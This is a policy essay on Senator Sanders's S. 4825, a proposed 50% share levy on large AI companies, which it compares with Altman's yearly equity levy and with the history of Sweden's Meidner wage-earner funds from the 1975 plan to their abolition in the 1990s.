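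A levy on newly issued shares would have little effect on a company that could pay for its growth out of profits. But AI developers depend on outside money, and even Alphabet has been selling tens of billions of dollars of shares. The levy would push them to borrow instead, which would make them more likely to fail in a downturn.

Employees' shares would count as newly issued on the date they received them, even if the company had promised them years before the law. If an engineer were due 1,000 shares, the company would have to issue 2,000. Larger companies could pay staff in cash instead, but start-ups often can't, so they use shares to attract people who could earn more elsewhere.

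A company could not reduce what it owed by buying back its own shares first. If it later bought back shares from private investors, the public's stake would rise above half. A company that transferred too few shares would owe extra shares. The Treasury would calculate these as if the rate were 60%. The penalty for not filing a tax return would be $1 million, which is trivial for a company with billions of dollars of shares at stake.

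### Altman's yearly levy

Sam Altman proposed a compulsory share levy five years before Sanders did. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* described an American Equity Fund financed by yearly taxes of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and 2.5% on private land, payable in cash. The fund would give every adult citizen money and shares. The company levy would apply in all industries because Altman expected AI to raise the value of the whole economy.

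The two levies differ mainly in speed. If each year's issue gives the public 2.5% of the company, earlier owners keep 97.5% of their previous stake each year. They have 78% of their original stake after ten years and fall below half only in the 28th year. S. 4825 would take in one day what Altman's levy would have taken in 28 years. The 5% that OpenAI discussed giving in 2026 equals about two years of Altman's levy. Under his plan, if a company grew by 10% a year, the value of an owner's shares would have risen by about 7% a year. Altman argued that the rate had to stay well below companies' growth.

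However, Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, warns that a yearly levy of new shares could eventually dilute private owners away completely, and that it would be odd to impose one in years without profits. Bearer-Friend and Polcz chose a one-time tax because even a low yearly rate would eventually lead to public control. Altman's plan partly avoided this problem by giving shares to individual citizens, who could sell them back to private investors. He also suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the rate, so that voters could not keep raising it.

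Altman told Sanders at a meeting in June 2026 that he could not support 50% but wanted to work together on the general idea of public ownership, according to people who described the conversation to Fortune (2026).

### Whether humanity's knowledge justifies compulsion

S. 4825 opens by declaring AI a "public resource" whose value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence": books, songs, journalism, computer code, research and conversations. Companies trained their models on this material, mostly without permission or payment, so Sanders argues that the public should share in the resulting wealth. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* cites Altman's statement that models learned from our "collective experience". Public money also helped develop AI. The US Navy funded one of the first neural networks in the 1950s, and a government-funded Canadian research institute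 supported the field when few companies were interested.

Part of this argument concerns specific people whose work the companies copied. Ilya Somin, a law professor, replies in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that those people should sue for damages, as many already have. Giving the government shares would not compensate them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think lawsuits and licences will bring most creators very little and do nothing for people whose faces, voices and conversations the companies collected. They point to a 2025 settlement in which the facial-recognition company Clearview AI gave a 23% stake to people whose images it had collected. That case supports paying compensation in shares, but the shares went to the people with a claim rather than to the government, and only after a court had approved the deal.

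The broader argument is that everyone contributed to the common stock of knowledge, so everyone has a claim on what companies make from it. Somin answers that this could justify taking half of almost anything, since refrigerators, houses and his own writings on democracy also rest on knowledge that others built up over centuries. Language models differ from these examples because they are made by directly processing people's works and can then compete with the people who wrote them. But this difference applies only to AI models, and the bill would also take half of companies that build data centres, chips and robots, many of which have never trained anything on the public's writing.

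Competition also weakens the argument that training on public material justifies a share transfer. Anyone can read most of the material on the public internet, and dozens of companies have trained models on it. If an input is free to everyone, competition should pass most of its value on to customers as lower prices. A successful developer earns more than its rivals because it has things they lack, such as better engineers, more chips or private data. The argument for a transfer is stronger where a company got material that others couldn't, or where only a few companies can afford to use material that is theoretically open to all.

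Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that without the public's data "the models are worthless". This is true, but the models would also be worthless without chips or engineers. When several inputs are essential, removing any one destroys all the value, so this test cannot show how much of the value each input created. The public's contribution might justify a stake of 5% or 80%, and the bill's findings give no reason why collective knowledge justifies 50% in particular.

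The argument also applies to more people than the bill would pay. Models were trained on the work of writers around the world, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If humanity has a claim to the wealth from AI, it is hard to see why only Americans should receive the dividend.

Sanders often points to the oil funds of Alaska and Norway. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). They sold companies the right to extract it. The Hoover Institution, a free-market think tank, adds that AI is not a natural resource and keeps its value only if companies keep innovating. Unlike oil, a model doesn't exist until someone pays to train it. Sanders answers that AI rests on a public resource far more valuable than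 oil (summarised in Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*).

That answer doesn't address timing. Norway claimed the resources under its seabed in 1963, before companies had found oil there, so they knew when they invested that the state owned it. Congress could similarly announce that companies must pay to train future models on public material. Claiming that the public has always owned half of a company is harder to justify after people have invested in it.

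So the collective-knowledge argument supports some public claim on AI models, but not a stake of this size or a levy on this range of companies. Supporters don't need that argument to justify compulsion, however. Governments tax wages and profits without proving that the public helped to produce them, and supporters could defend a share levy simply as a way to spread the gains from automation.

### What polls show

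The polling company Verasight measured support for the proposal on the day Sanders introduced the bill and the day after. Its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) randomly split 1,690 American adults into two groups and asked whether they supported a bill that would make AI companies give half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% in the group told that "a Senator" had proposed the bill and 64% in the group told that the senator was Bernie Sanders. With about 845 people in each group, the five-point difference could be due to chance. Verasight (2026) reports that even with Sanders's name attached, 48% of Republicans supported the bill.

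These numbers probably overstate firm support. The question had no "don't know" option, and 48% of the first group only "somewhat" supported the plan. When other questions in the same survey let people say they were unsure, about a third or more did. The question also described a fund that "the American public" owns, without mentioning that the government would vote the shares or that pension savings would lose value. People might answer differently if a pollster asked whether the government should take half of the companies in their retirement accounts.

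Support for government stakes extends beyond AI and beyond the left. After the Intel deal in August 2025, PUP Research surveyed 600 people and found that 71% backed the government taking stakes in American companies, with Republicans slightly more favourable than Democrats, according to The Washington Times (2025). Most Americans seem to like the idea when they first hear it. The polls are much weaker evidence of whether that support would survive a campaign by the companies.

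### The constitutional questions

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law in court. The main question would be whether the levy is a tax, which requires no compensation, or a taking of private property for public use, for which the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation." If a court decided that S. 4825 took property, the government would owe the market value of the shares, about $7 trillion by Sanders's estimate. That is more than the federal government collects in a year, and paying it would defeat the purpose of the bill.

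Somin considers the transfer an obvious taking, because shares are property and the government would be confiscating half of a company. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable box on a small part of her roof. He thinks calling the transfer a tax makes no difference, because otherwise the government could take half of a house by calling it a tax payable in land. He also stresses that Sanders wants control of the companies as well as revenue.

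Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that existing shareholders would keep all their shares, though those shares would be worth less. They also rely on *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which it then used to restore oyster beds. The Court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and the two professors think listed shares qualify too. The precedent gives them only limited support, because the empty shells gave Maryland no say over how oyster companies ran their business.

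Some court decisions distinguish a tax from a taking by whether the government demands something interchangeable, like money, or a specific asset. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call this the most substantial hurdle. Listed shares are close to money because anyone can buy and sell them at a known price. A founder's special voting shares in an unlisted company are much less like money, and S. 4825 requires new shares of that kind.

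The bill also defines the tax as a number of shares rather than a sum of money. Courts have accepted taxes paid in goods, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the largest open question is whether the government can assess a tax in something other than cash. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that a county could not keep property worth more than the tax its owner owed. That comparison is difficult when the tax has no set dollar amount. Congress could reduce the risk by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies pay in either cash or shares, but the public would then get no shares in companies that paid cash.

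Opponents could also argue that the levy is a "direct tax". The Constitution requires direct taxes other than income taxes to be apportioned, meaning that each state's residents must pay a share of the total equal to the state's share of the population. That would be unworkable for a tax on companies concentrated in California and a few other states. S. 4825 calls the levy an excise tax, which is a tax on an activity and does not have to be apportioned. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that its economic effect is closer to a property tax's. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on companies' foreign profits and deliberately left open whether Congress may tax wealth.

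The law is too unsettled to predict confidently how a court would rule. But several features of S. 4825 would trouble a court: a very high rate, voting rights, no option to pay in cash and a stated aim of controlling the companies. A 5% levy in non-voting shares would be much easier to defend.

### Investment and relocation

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who support the levy, expect it to reduce investment and say that public influence over companies could delay some kinds of development. They consider this a smaller danger than the harm AI is already doing, and think AI is profitable enough to keep attracting investment.

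A tax on past investments discourages new ones only if investors expect it to happen again. Under S. 4825 they would be certain of it, because every company that later passed $200 million in AI receipts would owe half its shares. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for shares in a start-up that have a one in ten chance of being worth $200 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. The average return is $20 million without the levy and $10 million with it. Since $10 million is what the investor paid, there is no reason to take the risk. The founders could offer a larger stake for the same money, but then they would bear the loss themselves, and some would choose another industry.

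Companies just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there. A start-up worth $4 billion with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, but another $2 million of sales would cost its owners $2 billion, so it would do better to turn customers away. Splitting the business in two would not help, because the bill adds together companies under common control. Selling it might help, because the founders could keep the full price if a larger developer that had already paid the levy bought the start-up for cash. A law meant to limit the power of a few large companies could therefore lead them to absorb their potential rivals. A rate that rose gradually with a company's size, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention as an option, would remove most of this problem.

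S. 4825 includes rules to stop companies from avoiding its requirements by moving abroad. If a foreign company bought an American AI company, the United States would generally still treat the buyer as American if the American company's old shareholders ended up owning more than half of it. It would also do so if managers ran the combined group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets or income was there. Groups with substantial business in the foreign country are excepted. These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to move its legal home to Ireland while keeping its business in the United States, but they would not stop founders from starting new AI companies in London or Toronto.

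R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would give China the lead in AI, and analysts who spoke to The Center Square expect companies to move offshore. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that DeepSeek built an efficient model in China, where the state plays a larger role in private companies. DeepSeek's example shows that state involvement does not rule out innovation, but its investors did not have to give up half their shares once the company succeeded.

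The direction of these effects is fairly clear, but their size is not. Neither the American Action Forum nor the Hoover Institution estimates how much investment would be lost, and a 5% levy would do far less damage than a 50% levy. No country has imposed a levy like S. 4825 on its leading companies. Sweden came closest in the 1970s, when its largest union federation proposed that companies issue new shares to employee-owned funds every year, in proportion to their profits.

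## Sweden's plan to move ownership to wage-earner funds

The plan came from LO, the Swedish Trade Union Confederation, and began as an attempt to fix LO's own wage policy. LO's economist Rudolf Meidner, working with Anna Hedborg and the student Gunnar Fond, published it in August 1975, and LO's congress adopted a revised version the next year. *Employee Investment Funds* (Meidner, 1978) describes the plan in English. LO expected the transfer of ownership to take decades, whereas S. 4825 would take half of a company at once. Parliament never enacted the plan, and the funds that Parliament created in 1983 were far weaker.

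### Extra profits from equal pay

From the 1950s, LO bargained nationally for equal pay for equal work, whatever each employer could afford. Suppose company A could pay each worker 60,000 kronor a year and company B could pay 45,000 for the same job. If LO negotiates 50,000 at both, B has to become more efficient or close, and the government helps its workers retrain and move. A's owners keep 10,000 kronor per worker that they could have paid in wages, or 10 million kronor a year if A has 1,000 workers.

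Meidner, who had helped design this policy, saw its dilemma. When workers at successful companies held back their wage demands, the companies kept the money as extra profit, and none of it went to low-paid workers elsewhere. The more successful the policy was, the larger these profits became.

*Contradictions of Social Democracy* (Ikebe, 2022), a history based on union archives, describes how workers lost patience. In December 1969, 35 miners in the far north went on strike without their union's approval. About 5,000 others joined them, and they won a 14% raise. Workers at Volvo soon won 12% in the same way, which suggested that profitable employers could have paid more. At LO's 1971 congress, six local branches of the metalworkers' union asked for a fund to absorb the extra profits.

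*Suggested Solutions*, by Meidner, Hedborg and Fond, reports that the vast majority of members who joined LO's study campaign in autumn 1975 considered these profits a problem, even though Sweden was in recession. These members were probably more interested in the funds than most. But workers as a whole were not losing ground. Ikebe cites research by Bengtsson which found that the labour share held up between 1950 and 1980 and that real wages grew faster than productivity. Meidner was worried instead about who owned the most profitable companies.

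### What the funds were for

Meidner wanted the funds to support the equal-pay policy by dealing with the extra profits, to slow the concentration of wealth, and to give employees more influence over the economy. The second aim concerned how companies paid for growth. When a company builds a factory with its profits, the factory belongs to the existing shareholders, so they get richer without saving anything from their own incomes.

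O'Neill and Furendal (2022), in *Work, Justice, and Collective Capital Institutions*, argue that the egalitarian reason for wage-earner funds also applies to today's world economy.

Meidner also accepted that the plan must not endanger full employment or investment, raise companies' costs, or push up prices. It also must not create new income gaps between employees. This ruled out sharing each company's profits among its own staff, because Volvo's workers would have gained much more than textile workers.

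### Shares in proportion to profit

Each year, every company above a certain size would issue the funds new shares worth 20% of its pre-tax profit. A company with a profit of 10 million kronor would issue shares worth 2 million. It would keep the cash as working capital, as Minns explains in *The Social Ownership of Capital*. The company could deduct the 2 million from its taxable profit, so the government would bear part of the cost.

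Meidner and Hedborg insisted that the funds receive shares rather than cash, because a fund with cash can buy only what owners are willing to sell. Around 1980, only about 130 of Sweden's roughly 100,000 joint-stock companies were listed on the stock exchange, and 3–6% of their shares were traded each year. Under the plan, the funds could never sell their shares and could own any proportion of a company.

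Because the levy depended on profit, a company would owe nothing in a year when it lost money. Under Meidner's plan, an unprofitable AI developer might owe nothing for years, however valuable it became, whereas under S. 4825 it would owe half its shares.

Meidner proposed that the plan cover only companies above a certain size, with the threshold set between 50 and 100 employees. In 1972 fewer than 2% of Swedish companies had at least 50 employees, but they employed two-thirds of the workers. He wanted to leave out small family firms partly because their owners could take profit as salary. Many union members disliked this exclusion. In the hotel and restaurant union, 95% of members worked at firms with fewer than 20 employees, and the 1976 congress voted to set the threshold "as low as possible".

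The 1976 version of the plan also recommended pricing the new shares by the value of the company's assets rather than at the stock-market price, because Sweden's market was small and large shareholders could manipulate it. If shares traded at twice the value of the assets behind them, the funds would get half as many shares at the market price as at the asset-based price.

### Years to a majority

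Suppose a company has N shares and equity of E, meaning its assets minus its debts. Its yearly profit is a fraction r of equity, and the levy takes a fraction τ of profit. The company owes the funds shares worth τrE. If each share is worth E / N, the number of new shares is

τrE ÷ (E / N) = τrN

The total therefore grows from N to N(1 + τr) in the first year. If r stays the same, there are N(1 + τr)^n shares after n years. Private owners still have their original N, so

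private owners' fraction = (1 + τr)^−n

The funds own half when (1 + τr)^n = 2, which gives

n = ln 2 / ln(1 + τr)

With a 20% levy and a 10% profit, τr is 0.02, and n is 0.693 / 0.0198, or 35 years.

| Yearly profit as a share of equity | Years until the funds own half | Funds' stake after 20 years, by the formula | Funds' stake after 20 years, in LO's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 18% | 18% |
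| 10% | 35 | 33% | 32% |
| 15% | 23 | 45% | 43% |
| 20% | 18 | 54% | 52% |

LO's figures are slightly lower because Meidner compared the new shares with the company's capital at the end of the year, after it had grown. *Ett Sverige med Meidners löntagarfonder* (Erixon and Hortlund 2005) reproduces his example. A company starts with capital of 100,000 and makes a profit of 10,000. It pays out 4,000 in dividends and tax and keeps 6,000, of which 2,000 belongs to the fund. The fund then owns 2,000 of 106,000, or 1.89%, while the formula gives 1.96%. By Meidner's method, the funds own 49% after 35 years and pass half in the 37th. His method matches every entry in LO's table to within a percentage point except one. At a 5% profit, the table gives the funds 74% after a century but the method gives 62%, so 74% is probably a misprint.

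Real companies' returns vary from year to year. In their critical study for the Swedish free-market think tank Timbro, Erixon and Hortlund applied the plan to the actual accounts of 16 large companies between 1980 and 2000. In the 14 companies with the longest records, the funds would have ended up with an average stake of 31%, close to Meidner's estimate. The stakes ranged from 14% of the property company Hufvudstaden to 44% of Electrolux. If the funds had spent all their dividends on more shares in the same companies, the average would have been 39%, and they would have held a majority stake in five of the 16.

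The funds would have given the unions influence over managers long before the 35 years had passed. Erixon and Hortlund calculate that the funds would have been the largest single shareholder in Volvo and the drug company Astra by 1982, after two years. This comparison counts allied shareholders separately, so it exaggerates how easily the funds could have outvoted the old owners.

### Who would have voted the shares

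Under LO's plan, the local union would vote the first 20% of a company's shares, and a fund covering the whole industry would vote any shares above that. Unions in the industry would choose about half of the fund's board, and other unions, including those in the public sector, would choose most of the rest. One or two members would represent society at large.

At a 10% profit, the funds would take about 12 years to own 20% of a company's shares, and until then only the local union would vote those shares. Meidner worried that workers with full control of one company would put its interests ahead of those of other workers, which he called "company egoism". He proposed the industry funds to prevent this, but he also wanted to avoid running everything from Stockholm.

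Some Swedish companies had old shares with 1,000 times as many votes as their other shares, so LO wanted the law to guarantee that the funds' shares would not carry fewer votes. S. 4825 deals with the same problem by requiring new shares of every class.

A central fund would manage the dividends. Erixon and Hortlund report that Meidner and his colleagues wanted to set aside about a quarter of the dividends to buy shares whenever companies raised new capital, because the funds' stake would otherwise shrink. Much of the rest would pay for research, cultural activities and courses in economics, so that ordinary members could take on the work of an owner.

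### The case against individual shares

Meidner and Hedborg went to Germany and Austria in September 1974 to study similar ideas. From their train at Heidelberg station, they saw an advertisement showing a bank clerk giving a share certificate to a beaming worker. Hedborg pointed to it and asked Meidner, who was still considering a scheme of individual savings, whether this was what he wanted, and Meidner said no.

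One reason was that workers would sell their shares. Danish and Dutch government plans would have let people sell their part of a fund after about seven years. If everyone did, a fund would hold only the shares it had received in the last seven years. With a 10% profit rate and a levy of 20% of profits, its stake would level off at about 13%. The shares that workers sold would return to private investors, who would probably be richer than the workers.

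Meidner also distinguished wealth from power. He and Hedborg wrote that owning washing machines or a holiday home would not change who controlled the economy. Owning shares would, but only if a single holder kept enough of them to win a vote. Meidner and Hedborg also rejected cash dividends for individuals, because members who depended on the money would press companies for quick profits. In LO's study campaign, 95% of those surveyed preferred collective uses to cash.

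The weakness of this argument is that the funds offered most workers nothing they could see or spend. Germany's metalworkers' union, IG Metall, had opposed funds partly for this reason, and by 1981 the new president of its Swedish counterpart was demanding "direct links" to members' pockets. A social dividend would have met part of the complaint, since a fund can pay out cash and keep its shares. Meidner's fear about short-term pressure may have been justified, but people have little reason to defend a fund that pays them nothing.

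Swedish employers proposed almost the opposite in a 1976 report by a group under Erland Waldenström, the head of a mining company. The report favoured voluntary agreements that would give shares to individual workers without changing who controlled the companies. The group hoped this would increase saving and motivate staff.

### Whether owners would drain the companies

LO argued that the levy would not harm investment because the money stayed in the company. Erixon and Hortlund reply that owners would try to get their money out before they lost control. Suppose a company earns 10% on its capital and pays 30% tax, so shareholders get 7%. The levy reduces this to 5.6%. If they insist on 7%, the company has to pay the difference out of its capital. As its equity shrinks, each year's new shares make up a larger part of the company, and the funds take over sooner. On these assumptions, the funds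 would own half the company in about 20 years instead of 35, and the company would have lost a quarter of its capital.

Their example of the bearing maker SKF is more dramatic but less convincing. They calculate that if SKF's owners paid out its reserves over ten years, the funds would have a majority after seven. But they assume SKF could stop investing, and even stop replacing worn-out machines, without losing profit. Lower profits would have meant fewer new shares and a slower takeover.

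LO did not answer the basic objection, because it showed that companies would still have the money to invest but not that shareholders would want them to. Investors would also pay less for new shares that the levy would dilute, so companies would probably borrow more, as they would under S. 4825.

### Multinational companies

A multinational could also reduce what it owed the funds by shifting profits out of Sweden. If a subsidiary earned 10 million kronor and paid its foreign parent 9 million for the use of patents, it would owe shares worth 200,000 kronor instead of 2 million. Meidner admitted that this could be very hard to detect. LO suggested that if a company reported suspiciously low profits in Sweden, the levy could be based on a standard profit calculated from the whole group's results. It also relied on controls on moving capital abroad, and on employees who would know when the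 accounts looked wrong.

Even a majority stake might not give the funds control of a company. The LO researcher Lennart Nyström warned that if the funds took over IBM's Swedish operation, the operation would still have to make products that fitted IBM's systems. Hedborg noted that multinationals made up only 5–6% of Swedish industry at the time. The problem would be much larger with AI, because a foreign developer can keep its models and patents at home and sell access to them.

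### Unions as owners

Erixon and Hortlund point out that the plan would have made LO Sweden's largest owner and employer as well as its largest union organisation. A worker with a grievance might have needed help from the same movement that had chosen the company's board. Erixon and Hortlund also feared that LO would control newspapers, although the 1976 version of the plan suggested leaving media companies to non-profit foundations.

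LO's main safeguards were the local votes, the separate industry funds, and wide training so that many members could take turns in union posts. These would have spread power within the union movement but given little of it to anyone outside.

The sociologist Walter Korpi, a prominent Social Democrat, proposed "citizens' funds" instead, with boards that all citizens would elect. Meidner and Hedborg opposed this because they wanted the people who did the work to control production, and they feared state interference. The argument for worker control is harder to apply to a fund meant to share the gains from automation, since some of the people with the strongest claim to a say in the fund would no longer have jobs.

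## How Sweden's funds were reduced and abolished

LO could adopt a plan, but it needed the Social Democratic Party because only parliament could make companies hand over shares. The two were close, and about three-quarters of the party's members belonged to it through their union, according to Pontusson's *Radicalization and Retreat in Swedish Social Democracy*. But the party also wanted the votes of office workers, who had their own unions and leaned towards the centre-right.

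LO's congress adopted the plan in June 1976, three months before the Social Democrats lost a general election after 44 years in government. Dissent's *Sweden* describes the funds and nuclear power as the two new issues of the campaign. According to *Impasse & Breakthrough* (1981), the sociologist Hans Zetterberg thought LO's plan had provoked voters much as radical programmes had in 1920, 1928 and 1948. The plan may well have lost the party some votes, but the Centre Party, whose leader became prime minister, had campaigned hardest against nuclear power.

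### How the plan shrank

Meidner said that Gösta Rehn, who had designed the equal-pay policy with him, was "completely against" the funds (quoted in Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism*, 2025).

In 1978 LO and the party published a joint version. Companies would still issue new shares to the funds, but only if they had more than 500 employees, whereas Meidner had suggested a threshold of 50 to 100. Olof Palme, the party leader, thought the proposal was far from finished and did not want to fight the 1979 election on it, so LO and the party postponed a decision until 1981. The party still lost the election by a single seat.

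The state of the economy had also made it harder to persuade people of Meidner's argument that companies made too much profit. Westerberg (2022), in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, a history that draws on the funds' own archives, describes how wages rose 40% between 1974 and 1976 while exports slumped. Shipyards and steelworks were closing, and the government was soon subsidising or taking over failing companies. From 1978, Palme and the party's leading economist, Kjell-Olof Feldt, presented the funds as a way to increase saving and supply industry with capital.

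A small group under Feldt then wrote the version that LO and the party adopted in 1981. It gave up Meidner's demand that companies issue shares to the funds rather than pay them cash. The funds would instead buy shares at market prices, with money from a payroll contribution and a tax on profits, and would belong to the public pension system. Delegates at the party's congress still considered the decision historic, and they rose and sang the "Internationale" after the vote.

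Feldt's version also covered companies of every size. It threatened the owners of large companies much less than Meidner's plan did, but it imposed a new tax on thousands of small business owners, which gave them a reason to protest.

The party had no cross-party agreement to protect the funds. A state commission that included unions and employers had studied the question since 1974, but it dissolved in 1981 without a conclusion. By then the Liberals had become less interested in a compromise, and the industry representatives no longer wanted to discuss how to introduce funds.

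### The employers' campaign

The Swedish Employers' Confederation (SAF) started campaigning against the funds in 1978. That year its information director founded Timbro, at first as a publishing house, to spread free-market ideas more generally.

Between September 1981 and August 1982, support for the funds among Swedes fell from 27% to 15%, and opposition rose from 38% to 57%. Westerberg thinks it highly likely that the campaign contributed to this change. However, the Social Democrats adopted Feldt's version during the same period and an election was approaching, so some people may just have sided with the party they already preferred.

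The Social Democrats returned to power in the 1982 election, but the funds did not decide the result. Voters ranked them sixth among the issues, with employment and the economy at the top.

On 4 October 1983, the day parliament opened, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm. It was one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. Entreprenör, a business magazine, credits the idea to business owners from Småland, a region known for small companies. SAF organised and paid for much of the protest, and it borrowed the mass rally from the labour movement. Westerberg later called the mobilisation a kind of social movement with a wealthy and well-organised financier, according to Stockholm School of Economics' *Swedish business as a social movement?*

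Parliament passed the law on 21 December despite the march. During the debate, a newspaper photographer caught Feldt, by then finance minister, writing a rhyme at his desk. It called the funds "damned shit" that the party had now hauled this far.

### How the enacted funds worked

The law created five regional funds, which began work in 1984 under these rules:

- Companies paid 20% of their inflation-adjusted profit above 500,000 kronor, and could deduct the payment when working out their ordinary corporate tax.
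- Employers also paid an extra pension contribution of 0.2% of wages.
- Each fund could receive 400 million kronor a year, adjusted for inflation, until 1990. After that it would get no new money.
- The funds could buy shares only in Swedish companies. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and it could pass up to half of its votes to the local union there.
- Each fund had to pay the pension system a real return of 3% a year on the money it had received.
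- The government appointed nine people to each fund's board. In practice, seven of them were union representatives.

A company with an inflation-adjusted profit of 2.5 million kronor and a wage bill of 10 million would pay 400,000 kronor in profits tax and 20,000 in contributions. If inflation were 7%, a fund would have to earn about 10% a year to make its payments to the pension system without shrinking in real terms.

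The limit on votes was apparently Palme's idea. The government did not want any fund to become so large that it was responsible for running a company. Five funds with 8% each could still have together held 40% of the votes, enough to control many large companies, but they never combined their holdings.

We can compare these funds with Meidner's plan, using the formula from the previous section for a company whose yearly profit is 10% of its equity.

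| | Meidner's plan | The 1983 law |
|---|---|---|
| How the funds get shares | Companies issue new ones | The funds buy existing or new ones with tax money |
| Limit on votes in one company | None | 8% for each fund |
| New money or shares | Every year, indefinitely | Only until 1990 |
| Stake after eight years | 14–15% of each company covered | 2.6% of the stock exchange |

Lars Werner, the leader of Sweden's communist party, complained that hardly anything but the term "wage-earner funds" remained (Werner, in *Samhällsfonder inför 1990-talet*). Meidner similarly concluded that the funds did not differ in any important way from ordinary investment companies, and in *Why Did the Swedish Model Fail?* (1993) he judged that they had posed no real challenge to private ownership.

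### Eight years as investors

The union representatives on the boards had jobs such as factory worker, nursing assistant, shop manager and engineer, and none had managed investments professionally. The funds' chief executives had experience in banking or finance, and they made many of the decisions about which shares to buy.

Other investors often refused to work with the funds. In 1990 Trefond Invest, one of the five funds, had a large holding in the clothing company H&M and proposed an outside candidate for H&M's board, but the majority owner, Stefan Persson, said no. Trefond's chief executive thought it would have been "politically impossible" to propose someone from the fund. A private finance firm also agreed to invest in small companies with Trefond, but withdrew after a small-business lobby criticised the deal. The first head of the northern fund received anonymous hate mail.

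This hostility weakened. In SAF's own polls, 72% of entrepreneurs considered the funds the biggest threat in 1983, but only 14% did in 1988.

At the end of 1991 the five funds had 20.1 billion kronor. About three-quarters of it was in listed shares, mostly in the largest companies, which made the funds the eighth-largest owner on the Stockholm exchange. They had also put 777 million kronor into unlisted companies, with poor results. The state sold these unlisted holdings by July 1994 for about half their estimated value. The official in charge of the sale thought only five of the 52 companies had real prospects of growth, though he also blamed the recession and the short deadline.

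Judgements of the funds' performance depend heavily on the end date. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, used results up to 1989 and found that the funds had generally met their financial targets. At that point the funds were 7.7 billion kronor ahead of the required return. Share prices then fell for two years, and by the end of 1991 the funds were 2.3 billion kronor short. They would have missed the target even if they had matched the stock market.

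Two government agencies also compared the funds with share indexes. One found that the funds had done 1.5% worse, the other 5% worse. The second agency calculated that the funds would have had 20% more money if they had bought bonds. These results are disappointing, but not disastrous given that the boards were inexperienced and could invest only in Sweden.

The funds did less to advance their political aims. Pontusson and Kuruvilla found that the funds had little effect on equal pay and gave workers little influence over company decisions. A local union that received half of one fund's votes would have at most 4% of the votes in a listed company. According to Bildt's *Avveckling av löntagarfonderna*, the funds spent more than 90% of their money on shares that other investors already owned, so they supplied little new capital directly. The sellers could reinvest the money, but the law did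 not require them to invest it in Swedish industry.

### Abolition and the division of the money

Within a year of the funds' creation, the centre-right parties had a plan for closing them. Björhn, who had advised the group that wrote the plan, explained its reasoning in *Fondavvecklingen* in 1985. All 6.5 million people aged 16 or over would be entitled to an equal part of the assets, about 700 kronor each. To collect it, they would have to save at least 1,200 kronor in a share fund over two years.

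Björhn's group wanted to prevent anyone from reviving the funds, so it rejected leaving the money in the pension system, where a later Social Democratic government could have used it to restart them. It also decided against refunding the companies, which would have required selling the shares, reopening thousands of tax returns and defending a politically unattractive payment. Feldt called the payment to savers a "bribe". The Social Democrats won the 1985 election, in which voters ranked the funds only sixteenth among the issues.

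Carl Bildt, who led the conservative Moderate Party, and the leaders of the Liberals and the Centre Party proposed a new version in January 1990. They expected the funds to hold about 24 billion kronor by summer, or almost 3,700 kronor for each eligible person. But they capped each person's payment at 1,200 kronor, so at least two-thirds of the money would have gone to other purposes, such as research.

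Bildt became prime minister after the 1991 election. On 4 October, exactly eight years after the great march, he told parliament that the government would phase out the funds. The government's first bill proposed this. By then Sweden was entering a severe economic crisis and companies were struggling to raise capital. After long discussions, the government dropped the planned payment to savers and divided the funds' money between research and venture capital.

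In November 1992 the government put 6.5 billion kronor into two new venture capital companies, Atle and Bure. The businesses that had paid the most into the funds received large stakes in the two companies, and about 16,000 smaller businesses received shares in the companies' regional branches. In January 1994 the government gave around 10 billion kronor to research foundations and another 1.7 billion to turn two state universities into private foundations. Share prices had risen strongly by then, helped by the fall of the krona, so the government could give 8 billion more to research later that year. Westerberg puts the total at about 27 billion kronor. The state's auditors thought that rushed selling had cost 3 billion.

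Bure later invested in private hospitals and in private schools that the state paid for through vouchers. The Social Democrats used the last 370 million kronor to start a new public pension fund, the Sixth, in 1996, which invested in smaller and unlisted companies.

### Why the funds failed

The best-known explanation is that the employers' campaign turned the public against the funds. Furåker (2016) takes this view in *The Swedish wage-earner funds and economic democracy*. In *The Transformation of the Swedish Model* (2001), the political economist Mark Blyth argues more broadly that Swedish business spent years promoting free-market ideas, which eventually changed what politicians in every party considered sensible policy.

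But the order of events makes it hard to give the campaign all the credit. The Social Democrats dropped the compulsory share issues in 1981, before the campaign was at its most intense, and they passed the law less than three months after the march. Employers also had other ways to apply pressure, and Westerberg argues that their refusal to compromise made the Social Democrats weaken the plan repeatedly. The campaign also made it politically harder to extend the funds later, and the party promised not to give them new money after 1990.

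The party's leaders also had doubts. Feldt thought wage-earner ownership of business was unrealistic and Meidner's plan was a liability in elections. According to Warner's *What is it actually about?*, owners campaigned hard against the funds because they saw them as a threat to their existence, while most Social Democratic leaders, voters and union members thought the issue had little to do with their daily lives. New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* mostly blames the unions' centralisation, which allowed the leadership to give up Meidner's plan without facing an organised revolt, even though many activists wanted it.

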